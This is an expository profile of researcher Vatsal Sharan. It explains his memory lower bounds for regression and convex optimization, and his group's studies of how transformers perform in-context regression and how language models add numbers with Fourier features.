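# Vatsal Sharan: from learning theory at Stanford to the study of transformers at USC

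## Stanford and MIT: how much memory does learning need?

Vatsal Sharan is a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC) who works on the foundations of machine learning. Sharan's background is in learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data, computation and memory a learning task needs. Some of Sharan's more recent work uses that theory to investigate what language models compute internally.

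### Regression, gradient descent and transformers

Much of this work concerns linear regression, which means predicting a number as a weighted sum of inputs, with the weights found from examples. For instance, a rent might be predicted as an amount per square metre plus an amount per bedroom, and each known rent then gives one equation in the unknown weights. Sharan's lecture slides *Memory as a lens to understand efficient learning and optimization* work through a case with two weights, x₁ and x₂, and two examples, 4x₁ − x₂ = −10 and −8x₁ − 6x₂ = 4. Dividing the first equation by 4 and using it to cancel x₁ from the second gives x₂ = 2, and then x₁ = −2. This procedure, Gaussian elimination, needs no more examples than there are weights, but it must store all the equations at once. With d weights, that means d equations of d numbers each, so the memory grows as d².

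Gradient descent needs far less memory. It is a first-order method, meaning it uses only the slope of the error, and it repeatedly steps in the direction that lowers the error fastest. It only has to store its current guess, which is d numbers. In the slides, the guess starts at (−0.25, 0.98), shifts a little with each new example, and reaches (−2.01, 2.00) after twelve updates. That is nearly right, but it takes many more examples than two.

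The number of steps gradient descent needs depends on the shape of the error, which can be like a valley that is steep from side to side and almost flat along its length. Gradient descent is slow when the condition number, the ratio of a problem's largest to smallest curvature, is large. With a condition number of 100, a step short enough to avoid overshooting across the valley covers about 1 per cent of the remaining distance along it. Cutting the lengthwise error by a factor of 100 then takes about 460 steps.

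A second-order method also uses the curvature of the error, which lets it lengthen its step along the valley and shorten it across, and so reach the answer in far fewer steps. In linear regression the curvature is the same everywhere, so a single exact second-order step is enough. Storage is again the obstacle, because the curvatures of a problem with d weights fill a d-by-d table. For a million weights, gradient descent stores a million numbers and a second-order method stores about a trillion.

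A transformer is the kind of neural network used in most language models. It takes in text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or numbers, and first converts each token into a list of numbers called the token embedding. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes some information from other positions into every position's list, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, a small network that processes each position separately. After the final layer, the model uses the last position's list to compute probabilities for the next token.

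Training sets a transformer's weights, usually by some variant of gradient descent. In-context learning happens after training, when the model learns a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. Given a prompt with a few dozen inputs and outputs from an unfamiliar linear regression and one new input, a transformer trained on such problems will predict the new output well. Its layers must therefore be carrying out some regression procedure, which could be first-order, second-order or neither.

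### From sensor networks to a thesis on memory

Sharan's publication list describes the undergraduate research as localization in sensor networks, which means working out where scattered sensors are. Kumar, Sharan and Hegde (2013), in *Energy efficient optimal node-source localization using mobile beacon in ad-hoc sensor networks*, did this with a single moving beacon and the principle of maximum received power, and tried the method indoors and outdoors. The address on the paper is the Department of Electrical Engineering at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur, so Sharan probably took the undergraduate degree there. A 2014 paper with R. K. Bansal was already pure probability, a theorem about how long one random process takes to reproduce the opening string of another.

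Sharan earned a doctorate at Stanford as a member of both the Theory group and the Statistical Machine Learning group, according to Georgia Tech's talk announcement, *SCS Recruiting Seminar*. Sharan submitted the thesis, *New problems and perspectives on learning with limited memory* (Sharan, 2020), to the Department of Electrical Engineering. Gregory Valiant supervised it and co-authored all three results below; John Duchi and Mary Wootters served on the committee. Sharan was then a postdoc at MIT, and the theorist Ankur Moitra lists Sharan among former postdocs there. The postdoc must fall between the 2020 thesis and March 2022, by which time Sharan's papers listed a USC address.

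Sharan motivates his thesis by pointing out that machine-learning models and datasets have grown so large that memory has become a practical bottleneck. He then asks three questions.

- Are there inherent trade-offs between the memory that learning or optimization requires and the data or computation it requires?
- When can an algorithm learn from high-dimensional data with memory much smaller than the dimension?
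- When does accurate prediction depend on remembering observations from the distant past?

The second question led mostly to algorithms. One paper from those years, written with Edward Gan, Peter Bailis and others, describes how to summarize a dataset in 200 bytes and estimate its median and other quantiles from that summary. The other two questions led to theorems about what is and is not possible.

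### Predicting from the last few observations

Sharan began with the role of the distant past in *Prediction with a Short Memory* (2016), written with Sham Kakade, Percy Liang and Valiant. The paper appeared in 2018 at STOC, one of the main conferences in theoretical computer science. Its main example is the hidden Markov model, a process with n internal states that an observer cannot see. The process moves between states at random and emits a symbol each time. It can carry a dependency over an arbitrarily long stretch, so a good predictor would seem to need a long memory.

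The predictor in the paper has a very short memory. It takes the last ℓ symbols, looks up earlier occurrences of the same string, and predicts each possible next symbol in proportion to how often that symbol followed. Sharan and colleagues proved that the best predictor limited to the last ℓ symbols has an average error of at most I/ℓ, where I is the mutual information between past and future, roughly the number of bits of information the past gives about the whole future. The error is measured against an ideal predictor that is given a full description of the process and its whole history, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.

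For a hidden Markov model with n hidden states, the mutual information I between past and future is at most log n, because the past provides information about the future only through the current state. A window of (log n)/ε symbols is therefore enough for an average error of ε, no matter how long the starting state continues to affect the process. With enough data, this predictor can be learned from a single long sequence by simple counting.

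In the argument for the bound, the predictor at each step either does well or encounters a surprising symbol, one it could have predicted from the full history but not from the recent window. That symbol carries information about the history and is now part of the window. Since the past holds only I bits of relevant information, the surprises soon reveal all of it.

Sharan and colleagues illustrate this with a process that endlessly repeats a fixed string of n binary digits. If n is a million, the dependency spans a million steps. But the base-two logarithm of a million is about 20, and a modest multiple of 20 consecutive digits is usually enough to identify the process's position in the cycle.

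The amount of data needed, however, grows exponentially with the length of the window. With a 26-letter alphabet, a window of ten letters has about 141 trillion possible contents. Sharan and colleagues showed that for some hidden Markov models, no computationally efficient method can avoid this kind of growth if a conjecture about the hardness of certain constraint problems is true. An algorithm with unlimited computing time could succeed with far fewer observations.

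The theorem also concerns only average error. A predictor can score well by getting the easy moments right and still miss the few that depend on something said long before. The authors concluded that, for natural language, the theorem is a kind of negative result about average error as a measure, and that a different metric "might be essential" for systems meant to use long-range memory. That suggestion has held up less well than the theorem, because later language models trained on this sort of average error learned to use long contexts. Their success doesn't contradict the theorem, which shows only that a low average error is possible without using long contexts.

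### Linear regression on a memory budget

Elimination uses d examples and about d² memory, while gradient descent uses about d memory and more examples. In *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error*, Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019) asked whether any method lies between the two. Aaron Sidford was Valiant's colleague at Stanford and became a regular collaborator. Machine learning relies on first-order methods largely because they use little memory, so a method that used similarly little memory but had the speed of second-order methods would be very useful.

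Parity learning is a related discrete problem in which the weights and inputs are all zeros and ones, and each example reveals only whether the weighted sum is odd or even. Ran Raz had already proved in 2016 that a parity learner whose memory grows more slowly than d² needs an exponential number of examples. Ordinary regression on well-behaved data can't have such a severe limit, since gradient descent does reasonably well there.

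Sharan and colleagues proved their theorem for a stream of examples whose inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution, in which all directions are alike, and whose random noise is no larger than 2^(−d/5). Any algorithm with at most d²/4 bits of memory needs at least on the order of d·log log(1/ε) examples to find the weights to within a very small error ε with probability at least 2/3. An algorithm with about d²·log(1/ε) bits needs only d examples, because it can store them and solve for the weights.

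This was the first such bound for regression to cover memories much larger than a single example, but the gap it proves is small. For an error of 2^(−64), the double logarithm in base two is 6, so ignoring constants, a low-memory algorithm needs at least 6d examples, compared with d for the algorithm with ample memory. The best low-memory method Sharan and colleagues knew of, a relative of gradient descent called randomized Kaczmarz, uses about 64d. The theorem leaves open whether the true requirement is closer to 6d or 64d.

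For the proof, they modelled the learner as a layered diagram. Each layer is a moment in time, each point in a layer is a possible state of the memory, and each new example moves the learner to a point in the next layer. They divided the diagram into stages, one for each halving of the error, and showed that with small memory no stage can be very short. The tiny noise simplifies this analysis, and the survey *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (2023) calls it crucial to the proof, so the argument does not carry over directly to noisier data.

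Sharan and colleagues suspected that the real separation appears when the condition number, κ, is large. Known first-order methods then need a number of examples that grows as a power of κ, whereas a second-order method still needs only about d. They conjectured that, for any κ up to a polynomial in d, there are regression problems on which every algorithm needs either on the order of d² bits of memory or d times some power of κ examples, even to reach a small constant error. In the words of Sharan's slides, there would be no "1.5th order method". The slides, which cite work from 2023, still present this as a conjecture. The same perspective is also used in research on transformers, where it can help identify how a trained network solves a regression, according to the abstract of the MIT CSAIL talk *Memory as a lens to understand learning and optimization*.

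### Convex optimization with a million bits

Regression is a type of convex optimization, the task of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. In *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory*, Marsden, Sharan and colleagues (2022) asked how much memory this wider class of problems requires. Annie Marsden and her co-authors Sidford and Valiant were at Stanford, and Sharan did part of the work at MIT. The paper won a best paper award at the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), where Blake Woodworth and Nathan Srebro had posed the problem in 2019.

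In their setting, an algorithm learns about the function only through queries. In each query it submits a point and receives the function's value and slope there. It can keep only M bits between queries but can use unlimited memory while choosing the next point, which makes the lower bound stronger. The function has d variables and is defined on a ball of radius 1, and its values at any two points differ by at most the distance between them.

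Two families of methods receive the same information from each query but sit at opposite extremes in how much of it they store. Gradient descent keeps about d numbers and needs about 1/ε² queries to come within ε of the minimum. Cutting-plane methods work like a binary search in d dimensions, using each slope to rule out part of the region where the minimum might lie. They need only about d·log(1/ε) queries, which is optimal at high accuracy, but storing the cuts takes on the order of d² bits.

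Marsden and colleagues proved that an algorithm with at most d^(1.25−δ) bits of memory, for any δ between 0 and 1/4, must make at least about d^(1+4δ/3) queries on some functions when the required error is a sufficiently small inverse power of d. At δ = 0 the bound adds nothing, because about d queries are necessary anyway. The effect is largest at δ = 1/4. If d is 1,000,000, the memory limit is then d bits, or 125 kilobytes, and the minimum number of queries is d^(4/3), or 100 million. With about a trillion bits of memory, or 125 gigabytes, about a million queries suffice. These figures ignore logarithmic factors.

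The proof uses a function designed to be hard for an algorithm with limited memory. At each point, the function takes the larger of two values. The first comes from a random table A, with d/2 rows of d plus and minus signs, and it hides the second except at points almost perpendicular to every row of A. The second reveals information one direction at a time, and only if the algorithm keeps querying in new directions. An algorithm that stores A can avoid the points where the second value is hidden, but A is random and so can't be compressed. In the worked example, A has 500,000 rows of a million signs each, and a memory of a million bits can hold only one row.

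Marsden and colleagues turned this into a game. A player studies A and writes down a message of M bits. The player can then see A only by asking for one row at a time, and must produce k vectors that are nearly perpendicular to all the rows and clearly different from one another. The two obvious ways to win are to store the k vectors in the message, which takes about k·d bits, or to ask for all d/2 rows. The key lemma rules out a good compromise between them. If the message is a constant factor shorter than k·d bits, a player who wins with probability at least 2/3 must ask for at least d/5 rows. An optimization algorithm with a small memory faces the same problem repeatedly, and needs about d queries to relearn A each time it makes a little progress.

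Others have since strengthened the bound. *Quadratic Memory is Necessary for Optimal Query Complexity in Convex Optimization* (2023) extended the trade-off to memories close to d² bits for algorithms that use no randomness. In *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization*, Menart, Nikolov and Shamir (2026) proved that any algorithm with m bits, randomized or not, needs at least about d²/√m queries. An algorithm with a million variables and a million bits therefore needs at least about a billion queries, ten times the 2022 figure. For algorithms without randomness, they also found a sharp threshold near d² bits, where cutting the memory by no more than a logarithmic factor raises the number of queries needed from about d to at least about d^(4/3).

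These results support a broader idea from Sharan's talks, which is that no algorithm can improve much on the known memory-efficient methods without using substantially more memory. University of Maryland's *Memory as a lens to understand efficient learning and optimization* (2023), the abstract of one such talk, calls this a "perhaps curious dichotomy". The proofs do not yet establish it. At an error of one in a million, gradient descent is guaranteed to succeed within a trillion queries, and the lower bounds do not rule out a low-memory method that needs far fewer. Menart and colleagues know of only one such method with a formal guarantee, and it helps significantly only when the error is exponentially small in d.

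### Typical problems

All of these are worst-case results. The 2022 theorem rules out a low-memory algorithm that is fast on every convex function, but gradient descent could still be fast on the particular function an engineer needs to minimize. Marsden and colleagues also scale their hard function by 1/d⁶, and a short calculation shows that the all-zeros point is within 1/d⁶ of the minimum. The function is therefore hard only when the required error is smaller than that, which for a million variables means below 10^(−36). At errors of 1/√d or more, one in a thousand in this example, gradient descent matches the optimal number of queries, so having little memory is no disadvantage.

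The number of queries also doesn't determine the running time. Cutting-plane methods make fewer queries but do heavy computation between them, on the order of d³ steps in total even in their fastest versions, so a method that makes a hundred times as many queries may still finish first. People seldom use cutting-plane methods for large-scale learning.

Badly conditioned problems with the right structure can be easy to solve even with little memory. Sharan's slides describe a method from work with Jonathan Kelner, Honglin Yuan, Marsden, Sidford and Valiant. Suppose the curvature takes only two values, 1 in some directions and 1/κ in the rest. Steps of size 1 are safe everywhere, but it takes about κ of them to make enough progress in the flat directions. A step of size κ fixes the flat directions at once but badly overshoots in the steep ones. The method takes the large step anyway, then corrects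 the overshoot with small ones. For problems with several scales, it nests such sequences inside each other. Its memory use stays proportional to d, and it needs d times a power of log κ examples, whereas the conjecture gives d times a power of κ for the hardest problems.

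## The USC appointment and the first study of transformers

Sharan had joined USC's Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science by March 2022 and is an assistant professor there. The department is part of a computing school that USC launched in 2024 within its Viterbi School of Engineering. The school opened as the School of Advanced Computing, the name used in USC Viterbi's *Two USC Professors Win Inaugural Google Junior Faculty Awards* (2025), and has apparently since been renamed the USC Stevens School of Computing and Artificial Intelligence.

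Sharan's main faculty collaborator on language models is Robin Jia, an assistant professor in the same department who specializes in natural language processing. Deqing Fu is the first author of the group's study of in-context regression, and Tianyi Zhou is the first author of a later study by the group on how language models add numbers. Fu was probably a doctoral student whom Jia advised, alone or jointly with Sharan, since the same Google Research Scholar Award supported both Fu and Jia.

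Besides the 2022 COLT best paper award, Sharan's biography for a 2023 talk lists an Amazon Research Award (2022) and a CAREER award (2023), the US National Science Foundation's most prestigious award for junior faculty. The regression study won the best paper award at the SoCal NLP Symposium in 2023.

The CAREER project, "Computational Foundations of Modern Machine Learning", aims to rebuild parts of learning theory around modern requirements such as memory efficiency and robustness. When USC announced the award, Sharan said it was "rather surprising how little we understand about the fundamental principles" behind machine learning (Harrison, Dawson and colleagues, 2023, *Six USC Viterbi Faculty Honored with NSF CAREER Awards*). Sharan found this scientifically unsatisfying and also saw a practical problem, because current methods often can't meet the constraints of applications.

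### From memory to transformers

USC's summary of the CAREER project doesn't mention transformers, but the memory work has several documented links to the study of transformers. One link is through co-authors. In *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022), Garg, Tsipras and colleagues trained a transformer from scratch on artificial regression problems with 20 weights. Three of the four authors, Shivam Garg, Percy Liang and Gregory Valiant, had already written papers with Sharan.

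Garg and colleagues' transformer had a normalized squared error of 0.02 after 20 examples, one for each weight, and 0.0006 after 40. They did not establish which regression procedure the model had learned, and Sharan's group adopted their setup to find out.

The group's paper also cites the 2019 conjecture that first-order methods are inevitably much less efficient when the condition number is large. If the conjecture is right, a badly conditioned problem can help show which kind of method a network is using. The paper ends with the question of what transformers gain from access to a long history of examples, which is close to the thesis question of when prediction depends on the distant past. Sharan probably saw transformers as a new place to apply these ideas, but that is an inference from the papers.

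### Two routes to the same answer

Ordinary least squares, the standard solution to a regression, chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors. Let X be the matrix of inputs, with one example per row, and y the list of outputs. When there are enough examples, the best weights are S⁻¹Xᵀy, where S = XᵀX is the d-by-d table of curvatures. The hard part of computing these weights is finding the inverse, S⁻¹.

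Gradient descent never computes the inverse of S, but Iterative Newton, a second-order method, approximates it. It starts with a rough estimate M and repeatedly replaces M with 2M − MSM, using only multiplication and subtraction.

With a single weight, S is just a number. Suppose it is 4, so that the inverse is 0.25, and the first estimate is 0.05. The next estimates are 0.09, 0.148, 0.208, 0.243 and 0.2498. The relative error of an estimate M is 1 − SM, and a line of algebra shows that each step squares it:

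1 − S(2M − SM²) = (1 − SM)²

The error therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.64, then to 0.41, and after five Newton steps it is 0.8³², or about 0.0008. Gradient descent from a weight of zero starts with a relative error of 1. If each step multiplies the error by 0.8, it needs 32 steps to reach the same error. A sixth Newton step reduces the error as much as another 32 gradient steps, and a seventh as much as another 64.

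With many weights, each Newton step squares the relative error separately in each direction of the valley. In a very flat direction the first relative error is close to 1, say 0.999, and squaring it gives about 0.998. The gap from 1 roughly doubles with each step, so even a tiny gap soon becomes large. The number of Newton steps therefore grows only with the logarithm of the condition number, while the number of gradient descent steps grows in proportion to the condition number.

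In 2023 the leading explanation of in-context regression was that transformers perform gradient descent. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues had proposed this the year before and shown that a transformer's weights can be set so that each attention layer performs one gradient step.

When the weights start at zero, the first step of gradient descent makes them proportional to y₁x₁ + y₂x₂ + …, the sum of each input times its output. The prediction for a new input x is then proportional to y₁(x₁·x) + y₂(x₂·x) + …, where the product x₁·x measures how well two inputs line up. Attention does much the same thing: it compares the new position with each earlier one and mixes in their contents according to how well they match. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), an overview of deep learning theory, explains that the two computations can match exactly in a simplified version called linear attention.

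### Matching layers to steps

Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued for a different explanation in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression*, which appeared in 2024 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. They used the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers and 8 attention heads per layer. Starting from random weights, they trained it only on regression problems with 20 coefficients, up to 40 examples and, in the main experiments, no noise.

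To follow the calculation through the model, Fu and colleagues froze the trained model and fitted a new readout at each layer, a weighted sum that turns that layer's numbers into a prediction. The predictions improved in deeper layers, much as an iterative method's guesses improve over successive steps.

They then looked for a known method whose guesses improve in the same way as the transformer's. For each prompt, they listed the transformer's error after each example, from the first to the 40th, and made the same list for a known method stopped after k steps. They compared the two lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list is a positive multiple of the other. For each layer, they picked the k that gave the closest match.

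Between layers 3 and 9, the best-matching number of Newton iterations rose by about 3 per layer. The matching number of gradient descent steps grew exponentially with depth, and some single layers made as much progress as hundreds of steps.

The similarity scores alone would have been weak evidence. The transformer scored 0.991 with Newton's method and 0.957 with gradient descent, but both methods converge to the same least-squares solution, so some similarity is to be expected. The difference in speed is much stronger evidence, because a layer that performs one gradient step can't make as much progress as several hundred steps.

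A harder test used inputs with a condition number of 100. Half of the directions had a variance of 100 and half had a variance of 1, and Fu and colleagues changed the directions for every prompt so that the model could not learn one fixed rescaling that would make all the problems easy. The transformer still matched 21 iterations of Newton's method, the same number as on well-conditioned data. Gradient descent needed about 2,000 steps, so a transformer running it would have to do more than 160 steps per layer.

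They also trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one item at a time and carries forward a memory of fixed size. Its error was much higher, about that of Newton's method after five iterations, and a readout from the first of its 10 layers did as well as the full model. The LSTM most resembled online gradient descent, which updates its guess using only the newest example. Both fitted recent examples better than old ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's limited memory forces it to learn this way, whereas a transformer can use attention to go back to every example. They did not test this directly. The LSTM also had fewer parameters than the transformer, 5.3 million against 9.5 million, although early trials suggested that a larger one would do no better.

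### A transformer built to run Newton

Experiments like these show only that the predictions match. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer with k + 8 layers can run k iterations of Iterative Newton exactly. The first three layers set up the initial estimate, each of the next k performs one iteration, and the last five turn the result into a prediction. The layers' width needs to grow only in proportion to the number of weights.

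In the construction, the position of each example stores its input x and Mx, the current estimate applied to that input. The attention part compares x with the stored Mx of every example and adds up those stored lists, weighted by these comparisons, to produce MSMx. It subtracts half of this from Mx, and the MLP part doubles the result. The position now holds (2M − MSM)x, the next Newton estimate applied to x. An earlier construction by other researchers needed 13 layers for each iteration. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) also contains a construction with one layer per iteration.

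The proof shows that a transformer can carry out Newton iterations, but the trained model must work differently from the proof's construction. With 12 layers, the construction has room for 4 iterations, while the trained model's predictions matched the result of 21. The construction also uses a simpler form of attention than GPT-2 and lets every position use information from later ones, which GPT-2 does not allow.

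Fu and colleagues claim only that the transformer approximates some second-order method, not that the method is Newton's. BFGS, which estimates the curvature from successive gradients, matched the layers in a similar way. Conjugate gradient, which improves on plain gradient descent by using earlier steps to choose the next direction, converged more slowly than the transformer. The comparison with conjugate gradient matters because it is a first-order method that solves a problem with d weights in at most d steps, as Dutta and Sra (2024) point out in *Toward generalizable learning of all (linear) first-order methods via memory augmented Transformers*. On a problem with 20 weights, converging much faster than plain gradient descent therefore does not rule out every first-order method.

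### Gradient descent with a correction

Further work soon brought the two explanations closer together. Von Oswald's group had also described a variant of gradient descent called GD++, in which each layer changes the inputs as well as taking a gradient step. It shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they vary most, which lowers the condition number and lets the next gradient step make more progress. In *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024), Vladymyrov, von Oswald and colleagues proved that GD++ can converge as fast as Newton's method, up to constant factors. Fu and colleagues added a note to their paper citing this result as support.

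Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*, went further by working out the procedure from a trained network's weights. Their transformers had linear attention and no MLPs, and learned to fill in a missing block of a matrix, a task that includes linear regression. In the basic version, one attention head per layer was enough, and three numbers per layer described nearly everything the head did. The update rule derived from those numbers closely reproduced the network's internal values at every layer.

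For ordinary regression, the rule is GD++. Lutz and colleagues proved that it converges at a second-order rate and noted that it is closely related to Iterative Newton. This is more direct evidence than matching predictions, though it comes from a much simpler network than GPT-2. It also makes the choice between "gradient descent" and "Newton" partly a matter of naming. Plain gradient descent, with one step per layer, no longer looks like a good explanation of what deep transformers do on these problems.

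### Precision and unfamiliar problems

Other researchers have questioned whether the trained transformer is running a proper algorithm. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with 5 weights and 20 examples. As they added layers, the error at first fell faster than that of gradient descent, as Fu and colleagues had found, but going from 32 to 64 layers made little difference. The best squared error, around 10⁻⁸, was almost a million times larger than the error gradient descent eventually reaches.

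Their 12-layer model was also sensitive to scale. When they scaled the problems up by a factor of 10, its squared error grew by a factor of 10⁸. For an exact linear method run for a fixed number of steps, multiplying all the outputs by 10 multiplies the squared error by only 100. Liu and colleagues attribute part of this error to multiplication, which both gradient descent and Newton's method rely on. They proved that a single layer of standard attention with one head can't square a number exactly for all inputs.

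Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, used the same problem size as Fu and colleagues but restricted the training inputs to 10 of the 20 dimensions. The transformer did well on new problems in those 10 dimensions and badly on problems in the other 10. Least squares works equally well on both. Even on the familiar kind of problem, least squares had an error several orders of magnitude lower than the transformer's once there were more than 20 examples.

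That last gap is less damaging than it sounds, because least squares is exact on data without noise, except for rounding, and any approximation will look poor beside it. Fu and colleagues had themselves reported that progress slows in the last layers, and suggested that training does little to remove an error that is already tiny. The failure in unfamiliar directions is more serious because it rules out the idea that training on some regressions produces a general-purpose solver. The claim about speed still holds, but only for problems like those in the training data.

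Two papers from 2026 suggest that the learned method also depends on the network and its training. In *Transformers with CoT Discover Heavy-Ball Acceleration Through Training*, the transformers write out intermediate guesses before they answer. They first learn by imitating gradient descent but end up using the heavy-ball method, a first-order method that gains speed by carrying part of each step into the next. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, a small network learned to fit a line with a slope and an intercept. It appears to use a direct formula, because gradient descent needed four steps to match its accuracy and the network is probably too small to perform four.

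The group studied similar questions about other tasks in two papers from 2025. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, Sharan and co-authors at USC, Purdue and Google gave Google's Gemma-2-27B model pairs such as "Sydney, Canberra" and then a new city, so that it had to work out the country to name the capital. They found a pair of attention heads that seems to encode the country. When they copied the output of those heads from a prompt about universities and calling codes into one about cities and capitals, the capital of the first prompt's country rose from a rank in the hundreds or thousands to the model's top ten answers at least 73 per cent of the time. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, first released as "When Do Transformers Learn Heuristics for Graph Connectivity?", Ye, Fu and colleagues studied whether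 a transformer can tell which points in a network are linked by some path. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can solve the problem when no two linked points are more than 3ᴸ steps apart, which is 9 steps for two layers. Yet a standard two-layer model that was almost perfect on random networks of 20 points failed on nearly every network made of two separate chains of 10 points, where the longest path is 9 steps. From their analysis of the simplified model, they attributed the failure to training examples with longer paths than the model can handle, which reward the shortcut of guessing that two points are linked if both have many connections. When they removed those examples, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the real algorithm.

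## How language models represent and add numbers

The transformers in the regression study learned only regression, whereas language models pick up arithmetic while learning from ordinary text. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues, including Sharan and Jia, investigated how such a model adds two whole numbers.

They mainly studied GPT-2-XL, a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it, or trained it a little further, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. This limit keeps every sum within 520, the largest number the model handles as a single token. The fine-tuned model answered 99.74 per cent of held-out questions correctly.

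A model could do well on such a test by recombining sums it had memorized. Zhou and colleagues looked for signs of calculation by applying the model's final readout to earlier layers. This readout normally turns the last layer's output into a score for every possible next token. Between layers 20 and 30, the answer was usually wrong but often within 10 of the correct sum, and later layers corrected it.

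### A rough size and a last digit

They also applied the readout separately to the output of each attention part and each MLP part, to see which answers each favours. For 15 + 93, most MLP parts raise the scores of numbers near 108. The MLP part of layer 33 also favours even numbers, and the one in layer 45 favours numbers ending in 8. Nearly all the attention parts produce repeating patterns like these last two.

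Fourier analysis, the standard tool for finding repeating patterns, rewrites a list of scores as a sum of waves, each with its own period. A Fourier feature is part of the model's representation of numbers that repeats with a fixed period, such as 2, 5 or 10. A long period means a low frequency. Zhou and colleagues counted waves with a period of about 10 or less as high-frequency, and the ones that stood out had periods close to 2, 2.5, 5 and 10.

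A wave with a period of 520 that peaks at 108 has a height of 1 there and about 0.35 at 208, so it helps separate numbers near 108 from those far away. Its height at 107 is still 0.9999, which makes it nearly useless for telling neighbouring numbers apart. A wave with a period of 2 can easily separate neighbours, because it is high on every even number and low on every odd one. A wave with a period of 10 can peak at all numbers ending in 8, such as 98, 108 and 118.

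The long waves can be imprecise. If they narrow the answer to between 101 and 115, 108 is the only candidate that ends in 8. In this example, the sum of the five largest waves was enough to pick out 108.

### Removing the waves

To test whether the pattern in the scores contributes to the answer or is only a by-product, Zhou and colleagues removed either the low or the high frequencies from the outputs of the MLP modules, the attention modules or both. They then compared the model's accuracy with its unfiltered accuracy of 99.7 per cent.

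| Frequencies removed | From MLP parts | From attention parts | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 35.9% | 99.1% | 5.9% |
| High | 98.1% | 78.4% | 27.1% |

The MLP parts mainly supply the approximate size of the answer through low frequencies, while the attention parts mainly determine its remainder through high frequencies. (One sentence in the paper swaps the two roles, but it contradicts these results and the rest of the text.) The errors are consistent with this. Without low frequencies in the MLP parts, the model was typically off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high frequencies in the attention parts, it was off by less than 6.

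The MLP parts must also help compute the remainder, because removing the high frequencies from both the MLP and attention parts does far more damage than removing them from attention alone.

### What pre-training supplies

GPT-2-XL had learned these features before it was trained on the addition questions. When Zhou and colleagues started from random weights and trained the same network only on addition, it reached 94.44 per cent accuracy and had no high-frequency features. It approximated the answer and was often off by one.

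The contrast was larger for GPT-2-small, which has 12 layers and 124 million parameters. Trained from scratch, it reached 53.95 per cent accuracy. Zhou and colleagues then gave it token embeddings from a pre-trained model, froze them, and trained everything else from random weights. This version reached 100 per cent in all five runs and learned much faster. The pre-trained embeddings have strong waves with periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10, so the network apparently only had to learn how to use them.

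Evidence about other models is less direct. The open models GPT-J and Phi-2 showed similar waves when given four worked examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning. Their wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 in 93 per cent of cases for GPT-J and 73 per cent for Phi-2. The figure was 100 per cent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose internals Zhou and colleagues could not inspect. These errors are consistent with a model getting the last digit right more reliably than the overall size of the answer, but a person who forgets to carry a 1 makes the same kind of mistake.

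### Building the features in

If pre-trained embeddings help because of their periodic features, a designer could supply the features directly. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, did this with Mahdi Soltanolkotabi, also at USC. FoNE stands for Fourier Number Embedding. It represents any number as a single token and gives each digit two entries in the embedding, the cosine and sine of an angle:

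φ(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

For whole numbers, the periods T are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. Each pair is a point on a circle. On the circle with period 10, the number 18 sits at 288 degrees, the same place as 8 or 108. On the circle with period 100, it sits at 64.8 degrees. The period-100 circle would be enough in principle, but 18 and 19 are only 3.6 degrees apart on it, so a network can easily confuse them. They are 36 degrees apart on the period-10 circle.

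To produce a number, the model splits its final layer into pairs of entries, one for each digit. It compares each pair with the ten points that stand for the digits 0 to 9 and picks the closest, so it predicts all the digits at once.

The main test was adding six-digit numbers with three digits after the decimal point. With FoNE, a model with about 38 million parameters reached 99 per cent accuracy after training on 6,400 examples. Models with the usual embeddings, which split a number into single digits or short chunks, needed 409,600 examples, or 64 times as many. FoNE was also the only method to reach 100 per cent accuracy on addition, subtraction and three-digit multiplication. In another comparison, apparently on four-digit multiplication, it scored 98.56 per cent, compared with 81.21 per cent for single digits and 8.05 per cent for chunks.

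Tests of other periods support the design. With a period of 5 instead of 10, accuracy on decimal addition fell to 1.52 per cent because the model could no longer distinguish 2 from 7. Adding periods of 2 and 5 to the period of 10 made almost no difference.

These models were trained from scratch on arithmetic alone. For the conference version of the paper, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2026) added a simplified FoNE to an existing Llama model with about a billion parameters and trained it on another 15 billion tokens of mathematical web text. Its accuracy was 59.00 per cent on four-digit addition and 39.90 per cent on four-digit subtraction, compared with 51.35 and 29.60 per cent for the same model with the same extra training but no FoNE. There was no loss on a general knowledge test. The gains were much smaller than in the models trained only on arithmetic.

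*Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) sets out criteria for number encodings and rejects FoNE under them, though it accepts that sines and cosines make addition simple. Adding two numbers only requires adding their angles on each circle. Multiplication has no equally simple rule, which may be why FoNE does worst on it.

### Spikes and what a probe can read

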